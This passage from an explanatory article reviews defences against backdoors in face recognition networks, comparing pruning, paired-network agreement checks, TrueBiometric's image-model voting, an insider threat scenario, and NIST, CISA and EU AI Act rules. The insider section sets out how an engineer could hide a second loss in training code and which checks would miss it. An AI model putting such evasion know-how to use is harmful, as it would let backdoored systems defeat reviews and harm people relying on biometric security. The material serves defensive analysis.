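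The poison rate probably matters as well. At 5%, a batch of 1,024 pictures contains about 51 poisoned ones, so the network can learn the trigger quickly. At the lowest rate at which the attack still worked, about one picture in every two batches is poisoned. The main results don't show whether pruning works at that rate, or against an attacker who knows about pruning and chooses a trigger that the network learns slowly.

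### Two networks that have to agree

Unnervik and colleagues look for backdoors while the system is in use. They give each picture to two networks and check whether the embeddings agree. The embeddings of two networks aren't directly comparable, so a translator first converts one into the other's terms:

translated embedding = W · e + c

Here e is the first network's embedding, W is a matrix and c is a list of constants. Training the translator takes seconds and requires about 13,000 unlabelled faces. The system computes the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the second network's own embedding, and raises an alarm if the similarity is too low.

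Suppose the second network's embeddings are the first network's rotated by 90 degrees, so the translator changes (x, y) to (−y, x). Without the trigger, the first network gives the stranger the embedding (0.28, 0.96), which the translator changes to (−0.96, 0.28). The second network also gives (−0.96, 0.28), so the agreement is 1. With the trigger, the first network's backdoor makes it give the employee's embedding, (1, 0), which the translator changes to (0, 1). The second network doesn't have the backdoor and still gives (−0.96, 0.28), so the agreement falls to 0.28.

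Unnervik and colleagues tested the method with FaceNet and a ready-made network from InsightFace. Each backdoor made one person match one chosen victim. The table shows how often each pair of networks missed a picture with a large checkerboard trigger, at three alarm settings. The network named first in each pair kept its original embeddings.

| Pair of networks | Missed, with 0.1% false alarms | Missed, with 1% false alarms | Missed, with 5% false alarms |
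|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet, clean FaceNet | 14.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Backdoored FaceNet, InsightFace | 75.6% | 36.6% | 1.9% |
| InsightFace, backdoored FaceNet | 91.3% | 49.3% | 12.8% |
| Two backdoored FaceNets | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.0% |

At the most sensitive setting, with a 5% false alarm rate, a door that 500 employees each used twice a day would raise about 50 false alarms daily. A 0.1% rate would reduce that to one a day, but most pairs of networks would then miss most of the pictures with a trigger. An alarm also doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. At the 5% setting, pairs of clean networks flagged 13% to 31% of pictures with a trigger, presumably because the pattern covered part of the face.

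For networks with different backdoors, the last row of the table contradicts Le Roux and colleagues' objection that at least one of the two must be known to be clean. The method requires that the two networks don't share a backdoor, which is hard to guarantee if one company trains both on the same photographs. Unnervik and colleagues suggest getting them from different suppliers. They argue that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both, but the main experiments don't test such an attack. Le Roux and colleagues expect pairing to work against all-to-one backdoors too, but did not test this.

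### Asking image models about each photograph

In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) look for triggers in the pictures themselves. Their system, TrueBiometric, uses five commercial models that can describe images, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check each photograph for anything suspicious, such as a sticker, strange make-up or glasses that look digitally added. If at least three models flag a photograph, the system treats it as poisoned.

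They tried this on 100 pictures from each of three collections, two of which contain faces. The vote caught all 27 poisoned faces, but it also flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures in one face collection and 1 of 83 in the other. The sample is small, and a detector that missed one poisoned picture in ten would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time. GPT-4.1 alone did better than the vote on the faces, making no mistakes.

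At these rates, the system would wrongly flag between 70,000 and 320,000 untampered pictures in a set of 5.8 million. It would also need to send 29 million queries to outside companies, and many organisations couldn't share pictures of their employees' faces with those companies.

TrueBiometric is designed to repair flagged pictures instead of discarding them. It uses projected gradient descent to change each one until a classifier gives the correct name. Wahida and colleagues report 100% success, but this is a weak test because the same classifier is used to make the changes and to check the result. The changes are also large, with the biggest change to any pixel averaging 57 of 255 brightness steps in one face collection and 85 in the other. A stronger test would be to train a new network on the repaired pictures and see whether the trigger still worked.

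The repair also needs a classifier trained only on clean pictures, although the paper's threat model assumes that the defender has no verified clean dataset. And it needs the correct name, which a door system doesn't have when a stranger arrives. The main tests used existing attacks rather than attacks adapted to the five models. All five might classify real sunglasses, which Chen and colleagues used as a trigger, as normal.

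Some of the same researchers had earlier built BA-BAM, a system that added carefully measured noise to pictures that a separate classifier had flagged. Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022) report in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* that BA-BAM reduced the attack's success rate to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.4%.

### An engineer who can change code but not approve a release

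Suppose an engineer at the company writes training code. A colleague must review each change, an automated job trains the network, and a release manager signs the trained network. The engineer can't edit finished weights, replace the file on a door, lower the threshold or add a stranger to the employee's record.

The engineer could still hide a second loss in the training code if the reviewer overlooks it or colludes. The release manager's accuracy test wouldn't catch it, and a repeated run would reproduce it. TrueBiometric would find nothing because the stored pictures are clean and the hidden code makes its own triggered pictures during training. Early Identity Pruning might miss them for the same reason, and the engineer might be able to change it because it is also training code. The graph check was designed for this attack, and model pairing could detect the trigger at the door if the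 second network came from another source.

Even if all of these failed, an all-to-one backdoor would still need somebody to enrol with the trigger, and supervised enrolment could prevent that. Watchlists don't have this protection, because the engineer might try to make the network fail on one wanted person, who would not have to enrol or wear anything.

The engineer may also be able to copy a release candidate and tune an attack against it, which review and signing do not prevent. The company can limit and record downloads of the weights, and retrain the network before release so that a stolen copy is out of date.

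### Official guidance and the law

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy, AI 100-2, gives developers and regulators common names for these attacks. The March 2025 edition replaced one from January 2024. It distinguishes attackers by what they control, such as training data, labels, the model or the source code, and lists trigger reconstruction and model inspection among the defences. Companies are not required to follow it.

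The American National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It gives more practical advice, including hashes, digital signatures for approved changes to data, and a signed record of data origins that people can add to but not rewrite. One stated aim is that no single person can manipulate the data undetected. This guidance is also voluntary, and it concentrates on data, with less about a hidden loss in the training code.

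Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must have measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and adversarial inputs. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that doesn't obviously cover an employee with legitimate access. But the duty to deal with poisoned data isn't limited to third parties, so a vendor would be unwise to ignore insiders.

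Article 15 applies to face recognition only when the Act classes the use as high-risk. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. A police search of street-camera images would normally count. The Act prohibits police from identifying people live in public places, with some exceptions, and treats the permitted uses as high-risk. The category excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the office door with its badge reader or a phone that unlocks by face. The list's section on borders also excludes the verification of travel documents. The Act doesn't govern British police searches in Britain or TSA checkpoints in America.

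For remote identification, Article 12 also requires logs of each period of use, the database searched, the pictures that led to a match and the people who verified it. These minimum requirements don't cover pictures that led to no match, which an investigator would need after a successful dodging attack.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Meanwhile, European data protection law requires organisations to keep biometric data secure, but it doesn't list attacks on the model as the Act does.
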